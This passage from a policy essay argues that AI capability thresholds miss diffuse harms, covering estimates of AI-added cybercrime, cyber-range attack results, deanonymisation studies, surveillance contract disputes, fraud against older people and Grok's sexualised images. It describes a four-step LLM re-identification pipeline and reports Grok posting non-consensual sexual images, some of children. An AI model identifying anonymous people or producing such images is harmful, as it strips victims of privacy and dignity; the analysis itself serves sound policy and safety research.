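| Type of attack | Extra attempts per year | Share that succeed | Loss per success | Added harm per year |
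|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against small firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware and network takeover at large organisations | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
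| Data theft and extortion at large organisations | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Four kinds of elite attack | About 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |

The total is $67.9 billion, and open weights would double it to $135.8 billion. Public access with safety filters would still add $39.3 billion, while access for vetted customers only would add about $0.3 billion. To bring the amount added by public access below $1 billion a year, a developer's safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level without them.

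The estimated harm added by public access stays above $1 billion a year across a wide range of estimates for existing cybercrime. If existing cybercrime caused $100 billion in harm a year, public access would add $13.6 billion. With the same assumptions about AI, the added harm would fall below $1 billion only if existing cybercrime caused less than about $7.4 billion, and the FBI alone recorded more than twice that amount in 2024.

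The result is this robust partly because the threshold is so low. The internet forum post *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year?* makes a similar objection. If cybercrime costs over $1 trillion a year, then anything that makes attackers 1% more productive adds $10 billion in damage. Many ordinary software improvements, such as a better email program, might do that, and nobody wants to ban them just because fraudsters will use them too.

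This is a good objection to a rule that blocks every release above $1 billion in added harm. It has less force against a rule that only requires safeguards above that level, since an email provider already filters spam and closes fraudsters' accounts. A sensible rule would also subtract the harm the same software prevents, which Anterola and colleagues don't do in their main estimate. Their total falls to $43.1 billion if AI helps defenders enough to cancel half the added harm from the four most common types of attack, and to $18.25 billion if it helps them cancel all of that harm. Even the lower figure assumes that AI gives no help to the defenders of large organisations, who can afford the best tools.

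### Guesses among the inputs

The model's inputs are illustrative guesses that depend on one another. Anterola and colleagues adjusted the ten rows to total $500 billion, so an error in one row means an opposite error in other rows. They also acknowledge that the large share of harm from common, low-skill attacks follows from how they divided the total and is not an independent finding.

Ransomware is one of the easier parts to check. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiplied the same kind of quantities for a particular sort of criminal group:

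10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 0.064 chance of success × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

They then checked whether this was realistic. At an average ransom of $165,000 per successful attack, each group would collect $2.1 million, or $210,000 for each of its ten members before costs, which seems plausible for a criminal business. They also compared their results with worldwide ransom payments in 2024, which Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing firm, estimated at $813 million.

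In their figures, the total damage is about five times the ransom. If that ratio held everywhere, $813 million in ransoms would mean around $4 billion in damage. The two ransomware rows used by Anterola and colleagues come to $155 billion before AI, nearly forty times as much. The comparison is rough, because one of those rows also includes network takeovers without a ransom and Chainalysis can't trace every payment. But it would take a lot of untraced payments to make up the difference.

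The success rate for attacks on large organisations is also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use 60%, from tests on a simulated network. Multiplying the chances of completing each phase of an attack instead gives 8.4%, and they leave the difference as an open question. Using the lower figure would reduce the added harm at large organisations from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

Neither correction would bring the total near $1 billion, since phishing and email fraud alone account for $34.2 billion. But those two rows depend on similar guesswork. For example, if the average loss from a successful phishing attack were $1,000 instead of $10,000, phishing would add $1.9 billion a year instead of $19.2 billion.

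### A yearly total against a single incident

Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year only as an order of magnitude, because the figure in the California and New York laws applies to a single incident. In their table, only two of the ten types of attack, disruption of critical infrastructure and national-scale compromise, have an average loss above $1 billion per incident. Together they contribute about $10 million of the $67.9 billion.

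Attacks through suppliers average $500 million each, so a few might also exceed the limit. Even if all of them counted, the share would be only 0.3%. If the estimates are roughly right, a single-incident clause excludes nearly all the harm that AI adds to cybercrime.

Lukosiute and colleagues put the damage from WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, at up to $10 billion. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop the rare exploits such worms need, the added damage would plausibly be billions of dollars a year. This serious risk fits the laws and frameworks well because one worm can cause a disaster by itself. The estimate is lower than the tens of billions that Anterola and colleagues estimate for everyday crime, but the two estimates use different methods and neither is firm enough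 to rank them with confidence.

### Completion rates on cyber ranges

The 60% success rate comes from a cyber range, a simulated network that evaluators let a model attack. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, built this one to resemble a small, weakly defended company and called it The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps. Anterola and colleagues collected these results:

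| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7, with a smaller computing budget | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

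Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Two successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. Results also depend on the budget. Models got up to 59% further when evaluators let them process ten times as much text, with no sign of a limit, so a model that scores zero might have succeeded with a larger budget.

Newer models are tested on a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted way in. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess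 their resilience now. The evaluators had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

These results would not change the estimate of added harm much. If every extra attack on a large organisation succeeded, the total would rise from $67.9 billion to $79.9 billion, because most of the estimated harm comes from crimes that don't involve breaking into a large network.

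The number of attempts could matter much more. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI adds 10% to the 25,000 attempts a year at stealing data from large organisations. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9. At that price, another 25,000 attempts would cost $1.25 million and double the yearly total. A real attacker would have to get past the model's safeguards and the victims' security teams, so most attempts would probably cost more or fail. Still, 10% looks low for a model that works without human help. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that attempts may come to depend on what AI can do rather than on the number of criminals.

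### Whether one capability covers both kinds of attack

Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that developers don't need to decide whether a thousand small thefts equal one disaster. A model that can break into a bank can also break into a dentist's office, so the safeguards a developer adds because of the threat to banks also protect the dentist.

This is largely right for break-ins, because finding a way through a hospital group's network takes much the same ability as finding a way through a power company's. OpenAI also set its High threshold low enough to act early. It began treating released models as High in February 2026, before any OpenAI model in the table had completed The Last Ones.

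For other crimes, the reply is much weaker. Anterola and colleagues calculate that even a model that never completes the range would add $49.9 billion a year in harm, mostly from phishing, email fraud and simple malware. Part of this result follows from their method, which keeps the help with these crimes constant and changes only the success rate against large organisations. They haven't shown that an older model is as useful to a fraudster as Mythos Preview, although a model doesn't need to be good at hacking to write a convincing fake invoice.

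Range tests aren't designed to measure this kind of help. Every attack on The Last Ones uses the same fixed route into the network, so a model's skill at tricking employees doesn't affect its score. Barrett and colleagues found that AI helps ransomware groups most with getting in and running their first malicious code. On the range, models get stuck later, when they have to move between machines and copy data out. A model could therefore help criminals a lot at the stages where they benefit most and still score poorly.

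OpenAI's wording might cover some fraud. A High model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and the two examples are introduced with "including", so other bottlenecks could count. A gang that wants to defraud companies in thirty countries needs people who write fluently in the local languages, and a model removes that bottleneck. However, both examples concern hacking, as do the OpenAI tests that Anterola and colleagues list. A model could double the success rate of phishing emails without scoring any higher on those tests.

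A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it adds expected harm on a severe scale through high-impact cyberattacks. If $15 billion in email fraud counts as severe harm and email fraud can count as a high-impact cyberattack, a model that is mediocre at hacking could reach this threshold without reaching OpenAI's. Conversely, Anterola and colleagues note that a model could meet OpenAI's definition of High before it reaches Google DeepMind's threshold, because being able to automate attacks doesn't mean that enough people will use the model to cause severe harm.

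OpenAI's approach is easier to test, but it leaves out crimes that need little technical skill. Google DeepMind's approach could include them, but someone would have to estimate the harm, and estimates vary so much that the company could defend almost any answer.

### Designations and delayed releases

Two models from April 2026 show what a threshold changed in practice. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards, published its test results and started a trusted-access programme. Mythos Preview did better on the range, but no rule in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy applied to it, because the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks.

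Anthropic nevertheless restricted Mythos Preview more tightly. It said it didn't plan to make the model generally available (Fortune, 2026) and offered it to a small group of organisations that look after important software. Partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026). The aim was to let defenders find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached criminals, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

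Anthropic similarly kept the next version, Mythos 5, from general release until it had safeguards ready for Fable 5, which has the same weights but blocks more cyber requests, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Risk Report has no chapter on offensive cyber, although the blogger considers it the biggest reason for the document's changes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company held Mythos back for four months, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). In October, Anthropic opened its programme for verified security professionals to more applicants, with three levels of access.

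Under the exposure factors that Anterola and colleagues chose, Anthropic's restriction of Mythos to vetted users would have prevented far more diffuse harm than OpenAI's filters on public access. The filters would leave more than half of the added harm, and the restriction would leave less than 1%. Those factors are guesses, though, and ai.rud.is argues that equally capable models such as GLM 5.3 are already available without such restrictions. If so, restricting Mythos did little to reduce the capabilities available to criminals.

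Two further delays occurred in November 2026, and some news reports treated them as one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, and that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision. Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect and block harmful requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

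The release pause is the more relevant of the two, since classifiers can stop small crimes as well as large ones. It shows that a company can hold back a model over misuse without a cyber threshold. But Anthropic chose the standard itself and can change it. OpenAI would have to explain publicly why a model that met its definition of High didn't get the safeguards in its framework, whereas Anthropic could release its next model with weaker protection against hacking without necessarily breaking any rule about cyberattacks.

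It isn't clear that any Google model has reached the company's critical level for cyberattacks, so no comparable case shows how a threshold based on expected harm works in a real release decision.

### Crimes that stay below the trigger

Phishing is the clearest example of a crime that these thresholds miss. According to Help Net Security, the FBI received 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2025, more than for any other crime in its report. Fraud of all kinds accounted for $17.7 billion, or 85% of the losses. Investment scams and many email frauds require patience and good writing, and a criminal can commit them without breaking into anything.

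Credential theft is harder to classify. Tricking people into typing their passwords into a fake website takes no advanced hacking, but stealing a company's whole password database may require the abilities that OpenAI tests for. A small theft can also lead to a large attack, as when a stolen password lets a ransomware gang into a hospital. Anterola and colleagues treat each type of attack as separate to keep the calculation simple, but suggest that a better version would trace how one leads to another. In that version, some of the harm from a large attack would come from a phishing email that no threshold covered.

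Ransomware against small firms is a borderline case. OpenAI's High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened targets", which hardly describes a dental practice running old software. A model that can automate attacks on better-defended companies can usually attack the dental practice too, so the threshold covers the most capable models. It doesn't cover a weaker model that can attack only poorly defended firms, even if it can attack ten thousand of them.

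The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to assess the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". Lukosiute and colleagues think this could include AI that increases the number of smaller attacks. A phishing campaign against a million people could reasonably be called "large-scale", but it would be hard to call "sophisticated" unless regulators apply the word to the whole campaign rather than to each email.

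Companies mostly deal with these crimes through their usage policies. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for breaking the cyber-related parts of its policy, and concluded that how well attackers coordinate their work, rather than their technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic also says that the risk is greater across the whole course of an attack than in the development of new exploits, because criminals can work faster and hit more targets with fewer resources. If that is right, a threshold based on the difficulty of the targets a model can break into will miss many of the most harmful users.

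To find those users, a company has to combine small pieces of evidence from many requests. Each request, such as one for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, looks like ordinary office work. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days so that it can look for patterns across requests, according to ai.rud.is. It has already caught several attacks that it could recognise only by looking for such patterns. Keeping the data disadvantages customers who chose Anthropic's service on the understanding that the company would keep none of it.

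## Loss of privacy without a breach

When thieves steal records from a thousand clinics, at least a thousand victims could report a crime. People can also lose privacy without a theft. Suppose a nurse posts on a public forum under an invented name. Over five years she mentions her commute, her shift pattern, the year she qualified and a period of depression. Someone determined could always have identified her, but it might have taken a day or two, and nobody had a reason to spend that long on her.

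This protection is known as practical obscurity, and privacy erosion is the loss of it. Facts that were public or scattered become easy to collect, draw conclusions from and link to a name. Unlike data theft, privacy erosion doesn't require breaking into anything. The nurse's employer can lawfully read the forum, so there is no intrusion for a security team to detect.

### What people lose when they lose no money

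*Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2021) divides privacy harms into seven kinds: physical, economic, reputational, psychological and discriminatory harm, and harm to autonomy and to relationships. Severity floors defined by deaths and dollars cover parts of the first two. If the nurse's employer connects her to the account, it may pass her over for promotion, and her colleagues may treat her differently. She may also stop writing about her depression, a loss of autonomy that can happen even if nobody identifies her, as long as she believes somebody could.

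Citron and Solove also argue that minor privacy harms add up to significant ones when many actors cause them on a vast scale. According to a Jotwell review of their article, U.S. federal courts ask whether a specific person has suffered a concrete injury, which leaves little room for cumulative damage to society. Severity floors create much the same problem for privacy. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) criticizes the typology, noting that it comes from American case law and that people often experience privacy harms quite differently.

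### Guessing facts from ordinary posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of what language models can infer about people from their online comments. The researchers read 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and recorded what they could work out about each person's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, job, income and relationship status. Nine models then guessed the same facts from the comments. GPT-4, the most accurate, was right 85.5% of the time on its first guess and 95.2% of the time within three guesses. In one example, a person complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that they live in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

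The correct answers were the researchers' own judgements, so the test measured agreement with a careful human reader. The more important result was how much time and money the models saved. Human labelling took about 112 hours, or 13 minutes per profile. The models were about 240 times faster, at roughly three seconds per profile, and 100 times cheaper. After a commercial tool had deleted place names and other identifying details, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

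### Putting names to accounts

Models newer than GPT-4 can identify an anonymous person as well as guess facts about them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a web-connected AI agent descriptions of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names, links and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and gave a wrong name for 25. The process cost between $1 and $4 per profile.

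For larger numbers of people, Lermen and colleagues built a pipeline with four steps:

1. A model summarises the identifying details in a person's posts.
2. A search tool finds the most similar profiles in a large collection.
3. A stronger model compares the candidates and picks one, or none.
4. The attacker keeps only the matches above a chosen level of confidence.

Lermen and colleagues tested the pipeline on 987 LinkedIn profiles, looking for each owner's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At a confidence level where 99% of its matches were right, the pipeline found 45.1% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. At a looser setting, where 90% of matches were right, the pipeline found 68% of the accounts in a pool of 1,000 and 55% in the full pool. From this trend, they extrapolate that it would find an estimated 27% in a pool of 100 million, but they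 didn't test anything close to that size.

The people in these tests were easier to find than most, since they had linked the two accounts themselves and weren't hiding. In a harder test, the researchers split each person's Reddit comments about films into two profiles and tried to match the pairs. At 99% precision, they matched only 2.8% of them.

Many anonymous accounts also belong to people who aren't in the attacker's collection at all, and any name given to one of them is a false alarm:

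precision = correct matches ÷ (correct matches + wrong matches + false alarms)

Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method would find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision. Among a million accounts, that means nine correct names and at most one wrong one. They tested only 5,000 accounts without a match, far too few to establish an error rate of one in a million. A government searching a whole country for a few hundred dissidents might therefore accuse many more innocent people than this calculation suggests.

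### One text and no web search

In the newest study, *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used much less material. They gave models a single piece of writing and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews written in 2020 for ICML, a machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model couldn't have memorised them. Only one researcher, who had helped run the conference, handled the reviews, with the approval of an ethics board.

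Fable 5.2 also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released less than two months earlier. When Fable 5.2's stated confidence was at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time, so someone could ignore its less confident guesses and rely on the rest.

Fable 5.2's accuracy depends heavily on how much of a person's writing it probably saw in training. It identified 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people with none. Lermen and colleagues write that practical obscurity "no longer holds", which is too strong for people who rarely post, though the nurse has more reason to worry after five years on one forum.

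Deleting her old posts wouldn't help much, because existing models would keep what they had learned from them. Rewriting new posts helps somewhat. When Desai and colleagues had another model disguise the style of Reddit comments, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4%.

### Defences before and after publication

Organisations usually mask names and places before publishing interviews or medical notes. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested how well this works on synthetic interviews based on 822 real people who had discussed their identities on Reddit. The five best AI setups, all with web search, identified 47% to 48% of the people. In a sample of 143 interviews where at least one setup had already identified the person, at least one could still do so in 85% of cases after names were masked.

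Stronger editing can work much better. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports that adapting the rewriting to the details that could identify someone cut successful identifications to between zero and seven out of 53. But this only protects text edited before publication, which excludes the past twenty years of forum posts.

Wen and Li also told the models to protect privacy. Average accuracy on the sample fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, but some models still found the person and only left out the name. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview named nobody, yet the person's name appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews. Two of the five best setups used the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can run without a company's monitoring.

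### The cost of naming a population

At the $1 to $4 per account that Lermen and colleagues paid, an agency could investigate 10 million anonymous accounts for $10 million to $40 million. If human investigators spent four hours on each account and earned $50 an hour, the same work would cost $2 billion, 50 to 200 times as much.

The agency would identify fewer than 67% of the owners, because most would be harder to find than the Hacker News users. If it identified one in ten, it would have a million correct names, at $10 to $40 each. If 90% of its answers were right, it would also have about 111,000 wrong names, and some of the people wrongly named might face questions about posts they never wrote.

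Cheap identification creates two somewhat different problems. A stalker can identify one person for a few dollars. Identifying everyone would take a budget of $40 million, which is out of reach for most stalkers but small for a government or a large advertising company.

### Surveillance without an attacker

Institutions often already hold the data, as an employer holds its staff's messages, so they don't need to deanonymise anyone. A shop can also link forum posts to its customer accounts. AI companies hold unusually revealing records. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested whether a provider could tell who wrote prompts sent without names. At a 10% false-match rate, the provider could link at least one conversation to its author for 50% to 75% of users in a set of coding conversations and about 10% of users in a set of general ones.

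All of this can be lawful or covered by terms that people have accepted. When it is, there is no attacker to refuse and no incident to report, so capability thresholds are harder to apply to surveillance by governments and companies than to stalking or fraud.

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department had a public dispute over such surveillance. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a digest of the later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. Anthropic rejected the wording.

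Amodei (2026) gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but powerful AI can assemble them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and for a whole population. Amodei argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law hasn't caught up with AI.

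According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". The department mainly objected to a company deciding what the military may do. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, called Anthropic's terms "a private veto over lawful operations" and argued that officials accountable to the public should set the limits.

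Anthropic and the department may have meant different things by "mass surveillance". If the term covers only spying that is already illegal, Anthropic's clause added little and the department gave up little by disclaiming mass surveillance. If it also covers buying commercial data and having a model combine it, "any lawful use" would allow what Anthropic wanted to prevent. The government fairly objects that voters didn't choose Anthropic to fill gaps in the law. But until Congress fills them, accepting the department's wording would also settle the question, by allowing the surveillance.

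### A contract term, not a threshold

On 3 March, Hegseth declared Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk, and the department began removing them. This happened because Anthropic refused to "contractually authorize" the two uses, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

The courts have so far divided. In August a federal judge in California set aside one of the government's two designations. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, holding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. The dissenting judge warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the government's demands or be declared a security threat. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).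 Morse thinks the court probably will (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The dispute did not involve a capability threshold. Amodei's argument was partly about capability, since only a powerful model can assemble so much data, but the rule he defended would have applied equally to a weak model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for surveillance, so the company could have dropped the clause without violating the policy.

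Unlike a capability test, a contract can specify who may use a model and for what. This contract, for example, allowed lawful foreign intelligence work and protected only Americans from mass surveillance. But it bound only one supplier, so the department can look for another company with weaker terms. The people under surveillance also have no say in the terms.

### The four tests applied to privacy

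The table applies the four tests to two kinds of privacy erosion.

| Test | Naming millions of anonymous accounts | Lawful surveillance by a government |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Fails at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Fails at all three |
| Severity floor | Almost certainly fails | Almost certainly fails, unless it leads to a catastrophe |
| Counting rule | No obvious way to count incidents | Usually no incident to count |
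| Uplift | Probably passes, on cost and scale | Probably passes, on cost and scale |

Privacy erosion fails the first test because none of the three companies lists privacy or surveillance as a domain. It would probably fail the second test too. If the agency in the earlier example named a million people, each would have to lose $1,000 for the total to reach $1 billion, and $100,000 for it to reach $100 billion. Most would lose no money. Anthropic's definition of catastrophe could cover a government that used surveillance to make itself impossible to remove, but not the years of ordinary monitoring before that.

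The counting rule is harder to apply to loss of privacy than to small thefts. An investigator can try to count thefts and add up the losses, but if a government's model reads everybody's records every night, it is unclear whether that is one incident, one per person or none. California's law would exclude much of this anyway, because it leaves out lawful activity by the federal government.

The case for uplift is much stronger for privacy erosion than for ordinary data theft, because the older method identified almost nobody in the LinkedIn test. Under OpenAI's criteria, identifying people on this scale would probably count as "net new" compared with the tools of about 2021. It may also count as irremediable, since nobody can make an employer forget who wrote a post. Evaluators can partly measure privacy erosion by testing how many authors a model can identify. Wen and Li argue that developers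 should test for re-identification before releasing a model.

### Whether the model or its user matters more

Supporters of narrow thresholds can reply that this harm depends mostly on who uses a model and under what law. The same ability lets a hospital check whether its anonymised notes are safe to publish and lets an employer find the nurse. A threshold would cover both uses, and the safeguards it triggered might achieve little. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block deanonymisation, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Desai and colleagues found that even the models that refused most often refused on fewer than 2% of texts.

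This reply is largely right about government surveillance. A government that has an open-weight model and lawful access to the data doesn't need Anthropic's permission, and a law on what agencies may buy would protect people whichever model the agencies used. In a country that let its police read everything, they could do a lot of harm even with a much weaker model.

The reply is less convincing for deanonymisation. Hacking skill also serves both attackers and defenders, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind still have thresholds for it. The model also matters a great deal, since the share of Reddit comments that Claude could attribute nearly doubled from one release to the next. Part of this ability comes from the developer's choice of training data. A developer could try removing usernames from forum posts before training, which might make a model worse at identifying who wrote them. The developer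 would have to make that decision months before any customer agreed to a usage policy.

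## Harm that falls on vulnerable groups

Staab and colleagues showed that language models can infer a person's age, income and relationship status from ordinary forum posts. A fraudster could use this ability to find recently widowed homeowners. Such a fraud would have few victims compared with a mass breach, and its total cost might be far below any severity floor, but some victims could lose all their savings.

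### One total, two groups

Suppose one fraud takes $1,000 from each of a million salaried adults, and another takes $20,000 from each of 50,000 pensioners. Both cost their victims $1 billion, so a rule based on total losses treats them alike.

The victims' savings change the picture. Say each worker has $50,000 and each pensioner has $40,000. The worker loses 2% of it and the pensioner loses half. Economists often assume that losing a given percentage of your money hurts about as much whether you are rich or poor, which gives:

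loss of welfare per person = ln(savings before ÷ savings after)

The result is 0.020 for a worker and 0.693 for a pensioner, about 34 times as much. Multiplying by the number of victims gives a total loss of about 20,200 for the workers and 34,700 for the pensioners, so the second fraud does 1.7 times as much harm. But if each pensioner had started with $200,000, the pensioners' total would be about 5,300, and the first fraud would be worse. The ranking depends on how much money the victims had before the fraud, which a dollar total leaves out.

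The formula also leaves out how easily people recover. A worker can probably make up a $1,000 loss from a few months' pay, while a pensioner who can save $1,000 a year would need 20 years to replace $20,000.

The harm also depends on whether the criminal chose victims because they were easy to scam. Suppose a scam call works on one in 1,000 adults but on one in 50 people with early dementia. A criminal who made 100,000 calls would scam 100 people by calling adults at random, or 2,000 by calling only people with early dementia. An analyst who used the average success rate would badly underestimate the harm from a model that helps criminals find people with early dementia.

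### Fraud against older people

People aged 60 and over reported losing $7.748 billion to internet crime in 2025, 59% more than the year before, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). They filed 201,266 complaints, with an average loss of $38,500, compared with about $5,000 for people in their twenties. Among the older group, 12,444 people lost more than $100,000 each, for a total of at least $1.24 billion. That total exceeds the dollar threshold in the California and New York laws, but it comes from thousands of separate crimes, and a single-incident clause prevents those losses from being added together.

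There is less evidence about AI's role. People over 60 filed 3,143 complaints that mentioned AI and reported $352 million in losses. They made 14% of all AI-related complaints but suffered 39% of the losses. Their average loss was about $112,000, compared with $28,000 for everyone else who mentioned AI, though a few very large losses could explain much of the gap.

The FBI didn't record AI use among older victims in earlier years, so these figures can't show a trend. Older victims' total losses rose by about $2.9 billion in 2025. Even if all of the AI-related fraud depended on AI, it would explain only about 12% of that increase. The true share could be much higher because, according to the FBI, many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved.

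The best-known version of this crime, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, cost victims of all ages just over $5 million. Fake investments accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses. Criminals use chatbots to hold thousands of different conversations at once, and they generate videos of celebrities or executives recommending the scheme. Investment fraud also costs older people more than any other crime, at $3.5 billion in 2025.

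The FBI doesn't identify the models behind these complaints, so no developer had to respond to a specific case. Developers deal with such fraud, as they do with phishing, mainly through their usage policies, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability thresholds would hardly apply. Google DeepMind's exploratory level for manipulation might cover it if the company counted retirement savings as a high-stakes context and considered the expected harm severe.

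Dollar totals are an even poorer measure of harm to children. People aged 17 or younger filed 13,168 complaints in 2025 and reported $13 million in losses, about 0.06% of the national total. The average loss was $986, which measures almost none of the harm from crimes such as sextortion and coerced self-harm. Extortion was the most common complaint, and many of these cases involve sextortion, in which a criminal obtains a sexual picture and threatens to publish it. The FBI also describes a group called 764 that coerces children into harming themselves on live video, sometimes fatally.

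### The images Grok made

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X at the time of the events described here. Users could reply to a photograph on X and ask Grok's public account for a changed version, which the account then posted publicly. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Many came from requests to undress real women and children or put them in sexual poses.

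Three groups counted the images separately. The Times used two AI models, one to find images of women and one to judge whether they were sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, extrapolated from a random sample. The research group AI Forensics published an earlier count in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

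| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Men, women or children in sexual positions, in revealing clothing, or covered in suggestive fluid | 65%, or 3 million |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53%, of whom 81% appeared to be women |

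The three counts are closer than they appear. Roughly 43% of images in the AI Forensics sample showed women in minimal attire, close to the Times's figure. The Center's share is higher partly because the Center also counted men and children. None of the three organizations could tell from an image whether the person shown had consented, so the number of non-consensual images is lower than these totals by an unknown amount.

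The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample of 20,000 and scaled this up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and even the low end would be appalling for less than two weeks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which overstates the evidence. The 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and the Center's definition includes swimwear, so some of the images may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

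The harm done by a humiliating picture doesn't count towards a threshold measured in deaths, injuries and property damage, like California's, because the picture doesn't by itself cause any of them.

Uplift is harder to judge. Software for undressing people in photographs already existed, so Grok gave users little ability they couldn't have found elsewhere. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. But Grok posted more sexualised images than that on an average day. Grok differed from earlier tools because it was easy to use, reached a huge audience and published its results automatically, and a test of the model alone would have missed most of these differences.

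### How xAI and regulators responded

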